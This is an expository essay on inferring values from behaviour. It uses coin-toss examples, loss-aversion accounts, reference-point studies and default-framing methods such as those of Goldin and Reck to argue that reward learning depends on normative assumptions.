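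Their reply is convincing about complexity, but we can also restrict what a planner does. Suppose we require that people get more of what they want than they would by choosing at random. Under the reasonable decomposition, the woman's two choices score 0.75 in total, against an average of 0.5 for random choices, so it passes. The indifferent decomposition fails with 0 against 0, the anti-greedy one with −2 against −1, and the reversed one with −0.75 against −0.5. This one mild assumption removes three of the four silly rows, including the one that simplicity could not rule out.

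It hasn't removed the greedy decomposition, though, which scores 2 against 1 and on which nothing the woman does is ever a mistake. We could exclude that too by requiring her scores to depend only on how much money she wins or loses. But then a reward function on which a lost dollar counts double, paired with a planner that makes no mistakes, would fit her choices as well as the flinch does, and it would imply that she should decline the toss. This is considerable progress, since we no longer have to consider whether she hates money, but the disagreement between her two possible advisers remains. Each step also required an assumption that, however obvious it seemed, nobody could have inferred from her behaviour.

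Recent work has more often taken this route than contested the theorem. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that simplicity is not enough and concludes that any method relying on behaviour alone must make strong assumptions about how rewards lead to actions. It proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the researchers already know the reward, to provide a learning algorithm with examples of how the two are connected.

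The last objection is that people infer values from behaviour every day. When we watch a friend lose her temper, we know that she didn't want to hurt anyone, and other witnesses usually agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to people as much as to machines. If human observers agree, they must share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, and those assumptions didn't come from simplicity or observation. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong adds that we attribute preferences to someone in this way to find out what would satisfy her, which is a different purpose from predicting what she will do.

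This reply seems right to me, and it makes the theorem less discouraging. A learner could in principle be given the assumptions that people share, and these may be all it needs for most everyday choices. They imply that the woman would like more money and that the man who has never touched heroin isn't making a mistake. But people stop agreeing in the very cases that Slovic and Tversky studied, where sensible people looked at the same choice between gambles and disagreed about whether it was an error.

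## Loss aversion: one set of choices, three accounts of what the person values

Loss aversion divides sensible people in just this way. Suppose the woman has $1,000 and gets a better version of her coin toss: heads now pays $200, while tails still costs $100. She refuses again. If her loss-aversion coefficient λ is 2.25, and she otherwise takes dollars and probabilities at face value, the toss scores

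0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100 = −12.5

Declining scores 0, so she declines, although the toss would earn her $50 on average. The calculation predicts her choice correctly, but we can interpret the 2.25 in at least three ways, and they lead to different advice.

Account A places the extra weight on losses in the planner, the process that turns her values into choices. She values every dollar equally, but this weight distorts her choices. On this account, her adviser should take the toss.

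Account B puts the asymmetry in her reward function, which depends on how much money she ends up with. Each dollar below $1,000 matters 2.25 times as much to her as each dollar above it, perhaps because her rent is $1,000. She has made no mistake, so her adviser should decline.

In Account C, loss aversion is also part of the reward function, but it applies to the experience of losing. Losing $100 feels worse to her than winning $100 feels good, whether she is rich or poor, and that feeling is part of what she cares about. Here too the adviser should decline.

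### The same outcomes after a deposit

One more choice can rule out account B. An experimenter takes a $100 deposit from the woman. Once she has got used to having $900, he offers her a choice between $100 for certain and a coin toss that pays $300 or nothing. The sure payment leaves her with $1,000, and the toss leaves her with $1,200 or $900, the same final outcomes as in the first bet.

On accounts A and C, she counts from the $900 she now has. The sure payment scores 100 and the toss scores 0.5 × 300 = 150, so she takes the toss. On account B, the kink is still at $1,000. The sure payment brings her to that point and scores 0, while the toss scores −12.5, so she refuses the toss, as before.

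| Account | What she values | Source of the 2.25 | Choice after the deposit | Advice on the first bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | money, every dollar equally | planner | takes the toss | accept |
| B | final wealth, with a kink at $1,000 | reward function | refuses the toss | decline |
| C | money, and not suffering losses | reward function | takes the toss | decline |

If she switches, account B is wrong. Its defender might reply that the kink moved down to $900 when she paid the deposit. But then the value of ending up with $1,000 depends on where she started, which is account C. (The deposit is essential to the test. Without it, all the outcomes would be at or above $1,000, and account B would also predict that she takes the toss.)

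A second refusal is less informative. Account B predicts it, but so do the other two if she already thinks of the sure $100 as hers. She would then see the toss as a chance to win another $200 or lose $100, and would turn it down for the same reason as before.

### Why curved utility is a poor explanation

Economists traditionally explained caution by assuming that an extra dollar is worth less to someone the richer she is, which gives a smooth curve instead of a kink. Like the kink, this curve explains the refusal through the reward for final wealth, but it seems more natural than a kink at exactly $1,000. Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, proved that this explanation has absurd consequences for larger bets.

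The woman's toss is enough to show how the argument works. Let u(w) be the value of having wealth w, and u′(w) the value of one more dollar at that level. Suppose that she would refuse the toss at any level of wealth. Each of the $200 she could win is worth at least u′(w + 200), because the curve flattens as she gets richer, and each of the $100 she could lose is worth at most u′(w − 100). Her refusal therefore implies

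200 × u′(w + 200) ≤ 100 × u′(w − 100)

The value of an extra dollar must at least halve with every $300 of wealth.

If a dollar at her present wealth has a value of 1, the next $300 is worth at most 300 to her, the $300 after that at most 150, then 75, and so on, so no gain, however large, is worth more than 600. The first $300 she loses is worth at least 300, and each dollar after that at least 2, so a loss of $500 outweighs any gain worth less than 700. She would therefore refuse a coin flip that lost her $500 on tails even if heads paid a billion dollars, which hardly anyone would do. With λ = 2.25 and no curvature, she would accept if heads paid more than $1,125.

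The premise that she refuses at every level of wealth is strong, but relaxing it doesn't make the result much more plausible. If she would refuse only until she was about $3,000 richer, the value of a dollar to her would still halve ten times, and she would need a prize of more than $100,000 to risk losing $500.

The argument doesn't apply to Account B, because its kink is at a single point, but Account B has a different problem. At $1,020, the first $20 of a $100 loss would count at the ordinary rate and the other $80 at 2.25 times that rate. The total is 200, which exactly balances the $200 win. A woman who refuses the toss at $1,000 would therefore accept it if she were slightly more than $20 richer or poorer. This is hard to believe unless she happens to be near a threshold such as her rent.

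Rabin's result counts against expected utility theory only when utility is defined over final wealth, though it is often taken to refute the whole theory. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020) note in *Searching for the Reference Point* that a person can still maximise expected utility if utility applies to gains and losses from a fixed reference point. Safra and Segal (2008) show in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that similar arguments apply to general alternatives to expected utility, so abandoning the theory is not enough to avoid the problem. Rabin himself explained caution over modest stakes by loss aversion, which is compatible with both A and C.

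### Why more bets do not separate A from C

Accounts A and C assign the same score to every option, measured from the same reference point, so changing the stakes, the odds or the deposit won't distinguish between them. The adviser still has to decide about the first bet.

He might compromise by giving account C a probability q. Accepting the toss is worth $50 on account A and −12.5 on account C, so its average value is 50(1 − q) − 12.5q, which is positive until q reaches 80 per cent. But this assumes that a *gained* dollar is worth the same on both accounts. If a *lost* dollar is worth the same on both, the toss's value on account C shrinks to −12.5/2.25, or about −5.6, and the threshold rises to 90 per cent. He can't determine from her choices which unit to use, so even the compromise requires a normative assumption.

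Sometimes the adviser can avoid the conflict by changing the offer. If two tosses count as one bet, the woman has a one-in-four chance of winning $400, an even chance of winning $100 and a one-in-four chance of losing $200. With λ = 2.25, the pair scores 100 + 50 − 112.5 = +37.5, so the adviser would recommend it under both accounts, and she would choose it herself. On account C, this works only if she experiences the two results as one. If she watches each coin land and feels each loss separately, the pair scores −25.

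### How little one bet reveals about λ

So far the value of λ has been given. A learner has to estimate it, and the bet alone leaves a wide range of possibilities. Suppose the woman is exactly indifferent between taking the $200/$100 toss and declining it. In prospect theory, with money still in a straight line, this means that w⁺(0.5) × 200 = λ × w⁻(0.5) × 100, or

λ × w⁻(0.5) / w⁺(0.5) = 2

If she gives an even chance of a loss the same weight as an even chance of a gain, λ is 2. With the 1992 weights, which are slightly larger for losses, λ is about 1.85. Both values fit her choice, because the bet determines only the product of λ and the ratio of the loss weight to the gain weight.

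Curvature adds to the difficulty. When gains and losses have different exponents, λ also changes with the unit of money, as in the earlier conversion from dollars to cents. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv (2007) observe in *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory* that the 1992 figure of 2.25 was implicitly the ratio between losing and winning one dollar, so its definition depended on the unit of money.

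Real choices are also noisy. Suppose she refuses the toss 70 per cent of the time. In the Boltzmann model, with equal weights, a λ of 2.25 with a β of about 0.068 and a λ of 3 with a β of about 0.017 both fit this rate perfectly. In the first case she dislikes the bet a little and chooses fairly reliably, while in the second she dislikes it a lot and is often careless. Raising the prize for heads to $300 would help distinguish the two cases, because she would accept about 93 per cent of the time in the first and 50 per cent in the second.

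The reference point is the hardest thing to observe. Suppose she came expecting to leave $50 richer and measures gains and losses from that expectation. Declining the toss is then a loss of $50, and accepting it would leave her $150 above or below what she expected. With equal weights and no curvature, her indifference implies a λ of 3 instead of 2. An analyst who didn't know about the $50 would underestimate λ by a third.

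### Measuring λ without assuming the weights

Abdellaoui and colleagues designed a series of questions that separates λ from curvature and probability weighting without assuming an equation for either. They tried it on 48 economics students in France.

The experimenters first found the probability to which each student gave a weight of exactly one half. They used a chain of gambles to find three losses equally spaced in value for that student. They then offered a choice between the middle loss for certain and a gamble between the other two, and varied the odds until the student was indifferent. Because the losses were equally spaced, the probability of the worse loss must then have a weight of one half. They did the same for gains. The median probability was 0.59 for losses and 0.60 for gains, so most students gave a probability of 0.5 a weight below one half.

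Once the experimenters knew this probability, they could find the amount halfway in value between any two losses with a single question. They started with a loss of 100,000 francs and kept dividing the range, which traced the shape of the value curve for losses. They later did the same for gains.

In between they had to connect the two curves, since curves measured separately can't show how a loss compares with a gain. In the woman's case, the connection takes three questions. The answers here assume the 1992 weights and money in a straight line:

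- What certain loss is as bad as an even chance of losing $100? She says $45.40.
- What prize on heads would just persuade her to risk losing $100 on tails? She says $200.
- What certain gain is as good as an even chance of winning $200? She says $84.10.

The second answer shows that, for her, the chance of winning $200 is exactly as good as the chance of losing $100 is bad. The other two answers give the certain amount she values the same as each chance, so gaining $84.10 is as good for her as losing $45.40 is bad. Dividing the first amount by the second gives a λ of 1.85. The analyst doesn't need to know the weights, because the certain amounts already include them.

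For the median student, a gain had to be about 1.93 times as large as a loss to matter as much, and the ratio hardly changed with the size of the loss. But when Abdellaoui and colleagues calculated a coefficient for each student, the result depended heavily on how they defined loss aversion. They compared five definitions from the literature:

| What the definition compares | Median coefficient | Loss-averse students, out of 48 |
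|---|---|---|
| the value of a loss with that of an equal gain | 1.69 | 39 |
| the steepness of the curve at a loss and at an equal gain | 1.48 | 30 |
| the lowest value per franc of any loss with the highest of any gain | 0.74 | 15 |
| the flattest part of the loss curve with the steepest part of the gain curve | 0.43 | 13 |
| the steepness just below and just above the reference point | 2.54 | 35 |

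(For the two definitions that use extremes, they took the second most extreme value, to allow for mistakes in the answers.)

The coefficients below 1 come from very strict definitions and don't mean that the students preferred losses. Still, two learners may estimate λ = 1.5 and λ = 2.5 for the same person. Abdellaoui and colleagues point out that only the last definition separates loss aversion from the curvature of the two branches.

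The method has weaknesses. The largest loss was more than a year's income for these students, so all the losses were hypothetical. A consistency check also failed, because four questions that should have given the same probability had medians ranging from 0.52 to 0.64. Abdellaoui and colleagues also assumed throughout that each student counted gains and losses from zero.

### Finding the reference point

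Baillon and colleagues tested that assumption. They gave 139 students and employees of the Technical University of Moldova 70 choices between gambles. Each person had a one-in-three chance of playing one of their choices for real, and the average winnings of those who did were more than half the average weekly salary. The researchers selected gambles for which different rules for setting the reference point gave very different results, and kept the choices as uncorrelated with each other as possible. They then estimated each person's rule together with λ, curvature, probability weighting and noise, using the whole group's answers to make the individual estimates more stable.

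The two most common rules each had an estimated share of about 30 per cent. One was to count gains and losses from the status quo, and the other, called MaxMin, was to count them from the largest amount a person could be sure of getting. Another 20 per cent or so of people used the gamble itself as the reference point, comparing what they got with everything else they might have got. The remaining three rules had much smaller shares.

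These results mean that refusing both times in the deposit test doesn't confirm account B, though switching still rules it out. In the first bet, the woman can be sure of $0 by declining, so MaxMin and the status quo give the same reference point. After the deposit, she can be sure of $100. If she follows MaxMin, she counts gains and losses from there and refuses the toss again, even though account B is false. If the Moldovan shares applied to everyone, at least a large minority would refuse both times for reasons unrelated to a kink in final wealth.

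The estimate of λ also varied with the rule. Among people the researchers could assign to one rule with reasonable confidence, the median was 2.24 for those who used MaxMin, 1.51 for those who used the status quo, and 0.50 for those who counted from the smaller of the two options' best outcomes. The 1.51 deserves little weight because every outcome in the experiment was positive, so someone who counted from the status quo never faced a loss, and her choices contained no information about λ. Baillon and colleagues explain that the estimate differs from 1 because there was some chance that these people were using another rule.

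The model predicted about 70 per cent of the choices it hadn't seen. When the researchers asked the same question twice, people gave the same answer only 69 per cent of the time, so there was probably little left to explain. The rules covered only reference points that can be calculated from the amounts and probabilities on offer. Researchers would need different data for a woman who measures gains and losses from what her sister earns, or from the price she paid for her house.

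The researchers also had to assume that gains and losses have the same curvature, because estimates of λ can be badly biased when the two curvatures vary freely. The assumption removes the problem with dollars and cents too, but it would misdescribe many of the French students, whose individual curves for gains and losses were only weakly related.

### Gain-loss utility as part of the reward

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin gave account C a formal statement in papers of 2006 and 2007. Written as sums, the value of a gamble is

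V = Σ p(x)·v(x) + Σ Σ p(x)·q(r)·U(v(x) − v(r))

Here p(x) is the probability of outcome x, and q(r) is the probability of reference point r, which can also be uncertain. The first part is consumption utility, the value of having the outcome. The second is gain-loss utility, which compares each outcome with each reference point and counts shortfalls λ times as heavily as gains. The same equation expresses account C if both parts belong to the reward function, and account A if only the first does and the second describes how she goes wrong.

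The λ in this formula differs from the λ in the first calculation. A gained dollar counts twice, once as consumption and once as a gain, while a lost dollar counts 1 + λ times. With a fixed reference point, losses weigh (1 + λ)/2 times as much as gains overall, so a ratio of 2.25 requires a λ of 3.5. With a λ of 2.25 instead, the toss scores 50 − 12.5 = +37.5 and she accepts it.

Kőszegi and Rabin propose that the reference point comes from what a person rationally expects. In one version, intended for choices whose outcomes arrive much later, someone who takes a gamble comes to expect that gamble and compares each outcome with the others it could have produced. For the woman's toss, there is a one-in-four chance that she wins $200 and compares it with losing $100, and a one-in-four chance of the opposite. Otherwise she gets what she compares it with. With λ = 2.25, the gain-loss part is

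0.25 × 300 − 0.25 × 2.25 × 300 = −93.75

The whole toss scores 50 − 93.75 = −43.75, so she refuses. After the deposit, the toss scores 150 − 93.75 = 56.25 and the sure payment scores 100, so she refuses again. This version of account C therefore makes the same prediction as account B in the deposit test.

An assistant that used the whole formula as her reward function would also throw away some free chances to win money. Suppose someone offers her a free ticket with a 10 per cent chance of winning $100. Its consumption utility is 10. There is a 9 per cent chance that she wins and compares this with winning nothing, and a 9 per cent chance of the reverse, so the gain-loss part is 9 − 20.25 = −11.25. The ticket's total score is −1.25, so the assistant would throw it away. Baillon and colleagues note that models of this kind can rank a plainly worse option higher, and in their experiment people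 who chose such an option at least once were more likely to use the gamble itself as their reference point.

They also describe consumption utility as the "rational" part of the model and exclude probability weighting from it, since researchers usually regard such weighting as irrational. This convention is reasonable for predicting choices, but a learner that took the first part of the equation as the woman's values would rely on a normative assumption that no one had tested against her choices.

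### What changes for retirement policy

Pension policy shows what depends on the choice between A and C. German workers retire in large numbers at exactly the normal retirement age, and financial incentives don't explain why. Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, treat that age as a reference point: someone who works past it feels that she is losing years of leisure. They assume that she acts as though she were maximising

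U = u(x) + y + v(x, r)

where x is her years of retirement, y is her other consumption, r is the number of years she would have if she retired at the normal age, and v is the gain-loss part. In their simplest model, v is zero when she has at least r years, and each year short of r costs her an extra amount Λ. To measure how well off she is, they use

U* = u(x) + y + π·v(x, r)

Setting π to 0 treats the reference point as a source of bias, as in account A, and setting it to 1 counts the sense of loss as part of her welfare, as in account C. Her behaviour depends on U, which doesn't contain π, so Reck and Seibold leave the choice of π to the policymaker and calculate what follows from each value.

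In their simple model of loss aversion, raising the normal retirement age by a year improves welfare on both account A and account C. Suppose a worker would retire at 66 if no age were "normal", but retires at 65 because that is the normal age. When the normal age rises to 66, she retires at 66. On account A, she no longer retires too early. On account C, she can now work the extra year without feeling that she has lost anything. The gain is the same size on both accounts, because she retires exactly at the reference point, where v is zero, before and after the reform.

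The two accounts do differ about a worker who already retires at 68. In the simple model she doesn't change her plans, so the higher normal retirement age doesn't benefit her under account A, while under account C it makes her loss feel smaller. But neither account implies that the reform harms her. An adviser who can't choose between A and C can still recommend raising the age, provided he accepts the rest of the model.

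That condition matters because the simple model, taken literally, implies that the normal retirement age should be as high as possible. Reck and Seibold don't recommend this. Workers may also measure their consumption against a reference point, and if that effect were strong enough, further increases would eventually reduce welfare. Governments often combine a higher age with benefit cuts, which can leave the average worker worse off. Workers also might not take an extremely high "normal" age seriously. In the abstract of the journal version, Reck and Seibold (2026) claimed positive effects only for "local" increases.

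The other policy is a larger pension credit for each year that someone works beyond the normal retirement age. Here the advice does depend on π. On account A, workers retire too early by their own standards, and a large credit can correct the mistake. On account C, they have good reason to retire when they do. A moderate credit can still be worthwhile, because a worker who retires doesn't take into account what her decision costs the pension system. But a very large one would pay people to give up leisure that they value more than the extra work is worth, and would also worsen the system's finances.

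## Framing and defaults: what choices reveal when the presentation changes

The deposit moved the woman's starting point without changing the amounts she could end up with. Even smaller changes in presentation can affect choices. Suppose an internet company wants to use its customers' data for advertising. It can ask them to tick a box if they agree (opt-in) or if they object (opt-out). Both forms offer the same two options, but more customers share their data when sharing is the default. A learner that sees responses to only one form will mistake part of the form's effect for the customers' values. If it sees responses to both, it can tell that the form matters and, with a few assumptions, work out what some of the customers want.

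### Choice with frames

Economists traditionally describe a decision by the set of available options. In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) describe it by both the set of options, A, and the frame, f. Their examples of frames include the order of names on a ballot, the option an online shop has preselected, and a casino table on the front page of a holiday catalogue.

One of their models describes status quo bias. Each option x has a value u(x) and gets a bonus when it is the default. The person keeps the default if its value plus the bonus is at least as high as the value of every other option. Otherwise she picks the option with the highest value.

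An observer who doesn't record the frame may learn nothing about a person's values from her choices. In another of their models, a shopper multiplies the value of each product by the number of adverts she has seen for it and buys the product with the highest result. With enough adverts any product can win, so a list of everything she has ever bought from a given set is the whole set. If the observer also counts the adverts, her purchases reveal something about her values. When she buys a product with two adverts over one with three, she must value the first at least one and a half times as much as the second.

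Recording the frame still doesn't show which part of the behaviour expresses a preference. Salant and Rubinstein also describe a person who considers only the first few options that catch her attention and picks the best of those. Her choices when she has time to consider only one option reveal the order in which she notices them, and her choices when she has time to compare two reveal a different order. We call the second order her preferences because we assume in this model that people choose what they prefer when they think. If an observer records only which options are never passed over for others, the two orders play identical roles, so swapping them would leave the record unchanged.

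### A ranking that never overrules a choice

A cautious learner could trust only the choices that no frame reverses. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008; final version 2009) turns this idea into a rule. Option x ranks above option y only if the person never chooses y from any set of options that contains both, under any frame that the analyst considers relevant to the person's welfare.

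Bernheim and Rangel prove that this ranking has no cycles, however erratic the choices are, so an adviser who follows it won't lead anyone from x to y to z and back to x. If the person chose an option in one of the relevant situations, the ranking never places it below another option available there. Any other rule with that property ranks the same pairs or fewer.

But the ranking covers fewer pairs of options as more frames are included. Suppose, in the model with a bonus for the default, that an employee is choosing among three pension funds. The cautious fund is worth 1 to her, the balanced fund 2 and the growth fund 4. The size of the bonus depends on how hard the employer makes it to switch.

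| Situations the ranking has to respect | Largest bonus for the default | What remains of the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| no default | 0 | growth above balanced, growth above cautious, balanced above cautious |
| also a default she can change with one click | 1.5 | growth above balanced, growth above cautious |
| also a default she can change with a long form | 2.5 | growth above cautious |
| also a default she can change with a long form and a phone call | 3.5 | nothing |

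With one-click switching, the cautious fund scores 2.5 when it is the default and beats the balanced fund, so the rule no longer ranks those two. In the last row, even the cautious fund can beat the growth fund, by 4.5 to 4. The employee's values are the same throughout, yet an employer could remove the whole ranking by making the switching form tedious enough.

Bernheim and Rangel accept that the ranking can only get coarser as the analyst admits more situations. They say that across all conceivable situations people may contradict themselves so often that their choices would be almost useless as a guide. They propose excluding situations in which the person misunderstood her options, such as when American visitors to Britain step into the road after looking only to the left. This choice doesn't show that the visitors wanted to be hit by a car, but excluding it requires evidence about what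 they noticed, which the choice itself doesn't provide.

The rule has a practical problem too. Someone has to observe the same person under several frames, and most records show each person once.

### Goldin and Reck's method

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, found a way to learn from such records. They consider a choice between two options under two frames, and illustrate it with invented figures for the company that wants its customers' data. Under opt-in, 40 per cent of customers agree to share. Under opt-out, 65 per cent do. The method rests on four assumptions:

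- *Frame separability*: which option a customer prefers doesn't depend on the form.
- *Frame exogeneity*: which form a customer gets is unrelated to how she would choose on either, as when the company assigns the forms at random.
- *The consistency principle*: a customer who would make the same choice on both forms prefers what she chooses.
- *Frame monotonicity*: the form pushes everyone it affects in the same direction, so nobody shares her data only when sharing is not the default.

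The 40 per cent of customers who share under opt-in go against the default. By monotonicity, they would also share under opt-out. They are therefore *consistent choosers*, people who would choose the same option under every frame considered, and by the consistency principle they prefer to share. By the same reasoning, the 35 per cent who refuse under opt-out are consistent choosers who prefer to refuse. Because the opt-in and opt-out groups are comparable, Goldin and Reck can add these percentages and conclude that 75 per cent of all customers are consistent choosers.

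Let Y(0) be the share who choose an option when the frame pushes against it, and Y(1) the share who choose it when the frame pushes towards it. The proportion of consistent choosers who prefer the option is

Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1)) = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35) ≈ 0.53

About 53 per cent of the consistent customers prefer to share their data. The company doesn't have to show anyone both forms to find this out. (On the same assumptions, half of the students in the disease problem would choose consistently, and 44 per cent of those would prefer the certain programme.)

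The other 25 per cent of customers take whatever the default is. If all of them prefer to share, 65 per cent of all customers prefer sharing, and if none of them do, the figure is 40 per cent. The method can't narrow this range without more assumptions.

Dropping monotonicity widens it enormously. Suppose a fraction d of customers are contrarians who always go against the default, perhaps because they distrust the company. They share under opt-in and refuse under opt-out, so they look like consistent choosers on either form. The true shares are then:

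- consistent sharers: 0.40 − d
- consistent refusers: 0.35 − d
- customers who follow the default: 0.25 + d

None of these can be negative, so d can be as high as 0.35. At that point only 5 per cent of customers are consistent, all of them sharers, and the preferences of the other 95 per cent are unknown. Anywhere from 5 to 100 per cent of the population could therefore prefer sharing. The proportion of sharers among the consistent customers rises from 53 to 100 per cent as d increases, so Goldin and Reck can still say that most consistent customers prefer to share, but not that most of the population does. Without monotonicity, a majority may choose one option under each frame even though most people prefer the other.

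Random slips cause a similar problem, which matters for anyone who combines this method with a Boltzmann model. If every customer follows the default, except for 5 per cent who tick the wrong box by accident, then 5 per cent share under opt-in and 95 per cent share under opt-out. The formula would classify 10 per cent of customers as consistent choosers, half of whom prefer sharing, although nobody made a deliberate choice.

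### People who follow the frame

Goldin and Reck expect that, in many cases, customers who follow the default want different things from everyone else. Using 53 per cent as the figure for the whole population would then be an error, and its direction would depend on why people follow the default.

They consider two explanations. One is that some types of people are more passive than others, for example because they have less education or experience. If educated people also care more about privacy, the passive customers will be keener on sharing than the consistent ones. The other is that people follow the default when little is at stake for them. If those who dislike sharing feel strongly about it and those who like it hardly care, most customers who leave the form alone will again be people who would rather share.

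A learner that can observe the relevant traits can correct for them. Suppose that half the customers are graduates, and that the two groups respond as follows (the figures are invented, but they average out to the same 40 and 65 per cent):

| Customers | Share under opt-in | Share under opt-out | Consistent | Consistent choosers who prefer sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| graduates | 30% | 40% | 90% | 33% |
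| others | 50% | 90% | 60% | 83% |

If graduates who follow the default want the same things as other graduates, and likewise for non-graduates, the population figure is the average of 33 and 83 per cent, or about 58 per cent. The simple figure of 53 per cent was too low because non-graduates, who are keener to share, are underrepresented among the consistent choosers. The correction works only if education fully explains the connection between following the default and preferences.

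Goldin and Reck also suggest using a *decision quality instrument*, which changes how easily the frame affects people without changing what they prefer. An experimenter might give some people more time to choose, or make others memorise a ten-digit number first. A company could shorten the form.

In their illustration, 45 per cent of customers share under opt-in once the instrument makes them less susceptible to the frame, and 50 per cent share under opt-out. The consistent choosers are now the 45 per cent who share even under opt-in and the 50 per cent who decline even under opt-out. Together they make up 95 per cent of customers, up from 75 per cent. The consistent sharers have increased by only 5 points, from 40 to 45, so a quarter of the 20 per cent who became consistent prefer to share. Between 45 and 50 per cent of all customers must therefore prefer to share, although in the original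 calculation a majority of the consistent choosers did.

The correction for education and the illustration with the instrument both start from 40 and 65 per cent, but one gives a result above half and the other below. Both results are possible because the original data contained no information about the preferences of customers who followed the default. An instrument supplies that information for some of them, provided it does not change their preferences. Financial counselling, which Goldin and Reck suggest for pension decisions, might help employees see what they want, but it might also change what they want.

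Some philosophers and psychologists would object that people who change their minds with the wording have no preference that deserves respect. If they are right, 53 per cent is the final answer and there is nothing to extrapolate. Goldin and Reck allow for this view. It is also a normative assumption, and it would leave a learner with no values to act on for a quarter of its users.

### What pension records showed

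Goldin and Reck applied the method to 9,887 employees of a large American health care and insurance firm. Until April 1998, new employees had to sign up to join its 401(k) plan, a pension scheme to which employer and employee both contribute. After that the firm enrolled them automatically, at 3 per cent of salary, unless they opted out. Enrolment was 49.1 per cent under the old policy and 85.9 per cent under the new one.

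By the formula, 63.2 per cent of employees were consistent choosers, and 77.7 per cent of those preferred to enrol. A learner that pooled equal numbers of employees from the two periods would estimate that 67.5 per cent preferred to enrol, because it would count half of the passive employees as preferring to enrol and half as preferring not to.

The conclusions about everyone else depend on what Goldin and Reck add to the method's first three assumptions:

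| Further assumptions | Default-followers who prefer enrolment | All employees who prefer enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0–100% | 35.0–100% |
| monotonicity | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| monotonicity, and consistent employees are at least as keen on enrolment as the rest | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
| monotonicity, and employees with the same pay, age, sex and race have the same preferences whether consistent or not | 70.9% | 75.0% |
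| monotonicity, and within each such group people follow the default when they have little at stake | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The default affects only the 36.8 per cent of employees who follow it, so the middle column is the one that matters for choosing a default. The four basic assumptions leave the share of these employees who prefer enrolment completely undetermined. Both stronger models estimate that most of them prefer enrolment, but the estimate of 56.1 per cent has a standard error of 4.7 points, so it isn't clearly above half.

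Employees who earned more than $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those who earned less than $20,000. Among consistent employees, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment. Goldin and Reck estimate that in every group of employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000, most preferred not to enrol.

This could be a mistake, if young and poorly paid employees give too much weight to the present. It could also be sensible, because employees could keep the employer's contributions only if they stayed for two years, so anyone who expected to leave sooner had less reason to join. Goldin and Reck found that the preference for enrolment was weakest in groups whose members tended to leave within two years, and this relationship accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation between groups. This supports the second explanation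 but doesn't exclude the first, since the employees most likely to leave early may also be the most impatient.

The assumptions look fairly sound here. The firm didn't assign the policies at random, but employees hired before and after the change had similar characteristics. Checking monotonicity directly would require seeing the same employee under both policies. It would have failed if automatic enrolment had reduced participation in any group, but participation rose in all of them.

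### Biases that no frame reveals

The consistency principle is harder to check. It fails whenever a bias produces the same mistake in every frame. Goldin and Reck give an example involving present bias, an excessive preference for having things now.

Suppose, for example, that a man can have $100 today or $120 in a year, and the experimenter varies which is the default. By his own long-run standards, a year's delay reduces the value of money by 5 per cent, so the later payment is worth $114 to him. But when he chooses between now and later, present bias reduces that value by another 30 per cent, and he acts as though the payment were worth about $80. He takes the $100 whichever option is the default. The method therefore classifies him as a consistent chooser who prefers $100 today, although by his long-run standards he prefers to wait.

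An experimenter could detect the bias by also offering him $100 in a year or $120 in two years. Both payments are in the future, so present bias reduces their value to him equally, and he chooses to wait. The timing of the choice is then another frame, and because his two choices conflict, the method no longer draws any conclusion about what he prefers. His choices also can't settle which of the two to trust. Bernheim and Rangel point out that some people would trust the choice he makes at a distance, because temptation doesn't affect it, while others would trust the one he makes in the moment, because he appreciates a reward properly only when it is close.

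Loss aversion raises the same difficulty. If the woman refuses her coin toss on every form and under every default, she is a consistent chooser, and the consistency principle implies that she prefers to refuse. This rules out account A, on which loss aversion distorts her choices, but only by assumption. Goldin and Reck list the reference point as a possible frame, so an analyst could treat the $100 deposit as a frame. If she then takes the toss after the deposit, she becomes an inconsistent chooser, and the method does not determine what she wants.

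On account C, though, the deposit changes which results she will experience as losses. She cares about those experiences, so her preference depends on the deposit. The deposit is therefore not a frame, and frame separability fails. An analyst has to settle whether loss aversion is part of her values before deciding whether the method applies.

### Deciding what counts as a frame

It is sometimes easy to tell whether something that changes a person's choice is a frame. Goldin and Reck imagine someone who picks hot chocolate over ice cream in winter and the reverse in summer. The season is not a frame, because it affects how much she will enjoy each one.

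The launch of New Coke is less clear. In blind tests, drinkers preferred its sweeter taste to the original's by a large margin, and so did loyal Coke drinkers. When customers could see which one they were buying, the original outsold it three to one. If the label is a frame, many of these customers bought the wrong drink. But if they also enjoyed drinking the Coke they had grown up with, they made no mistake, and the blind test left out something they valued.

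Bernheim and Rangel propose testing such cases by imagining that the person hands the decision to someone else. A feature that stays the same can be part of the option, while one that necessarily changes belongs to the circumstances of choosing. A car's color can be part of the option because a red car is still red when somebody else picks it for her, but "chosen by her on a Tuesday" can't be, because it would no longer be true. The label on the bottle can count as part of the drink, because she will see it when she drinks, whoever bought it.

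This is a sensible place to draw the line, but Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that other analysts may draw it elsewhere. An analyst who counted every feature of a situation as part of the option would never find an inconsistency, because no option would appear in two situations. Nor could the analyst use one choice to predict what the person would want in another. Calling something a frame is therefore a normative assumption, even when nearly everyone would agree with it. A learner can discover that people choose differently when the options come in a different order, but its designers have to supply the assumption that the order doesn't matter to those people.

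### Why people stay with the status quo

A default is usually treated as a frame, but people stay with defaults for reasons that have quite different implications for their values. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave status quo bias its name and tried to isolate it with a questionnaire given to 486 students in economics classes at Boston University and Harvard.

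In one question, Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked students to imagine inheriting money from a great-uncle and having to invest it. They could choose a moderately risky share, a riskier share, a nearly certain return of 9 per cent, or a tax-free return of 6 per cent. Other students read that the inheritance was already largely in one of these investments, and that taxes and commissions on any change would be insignificant. The researchers varied which investment the great-uncle had held and how many alternatives there were. No student saw more than one version of a question.

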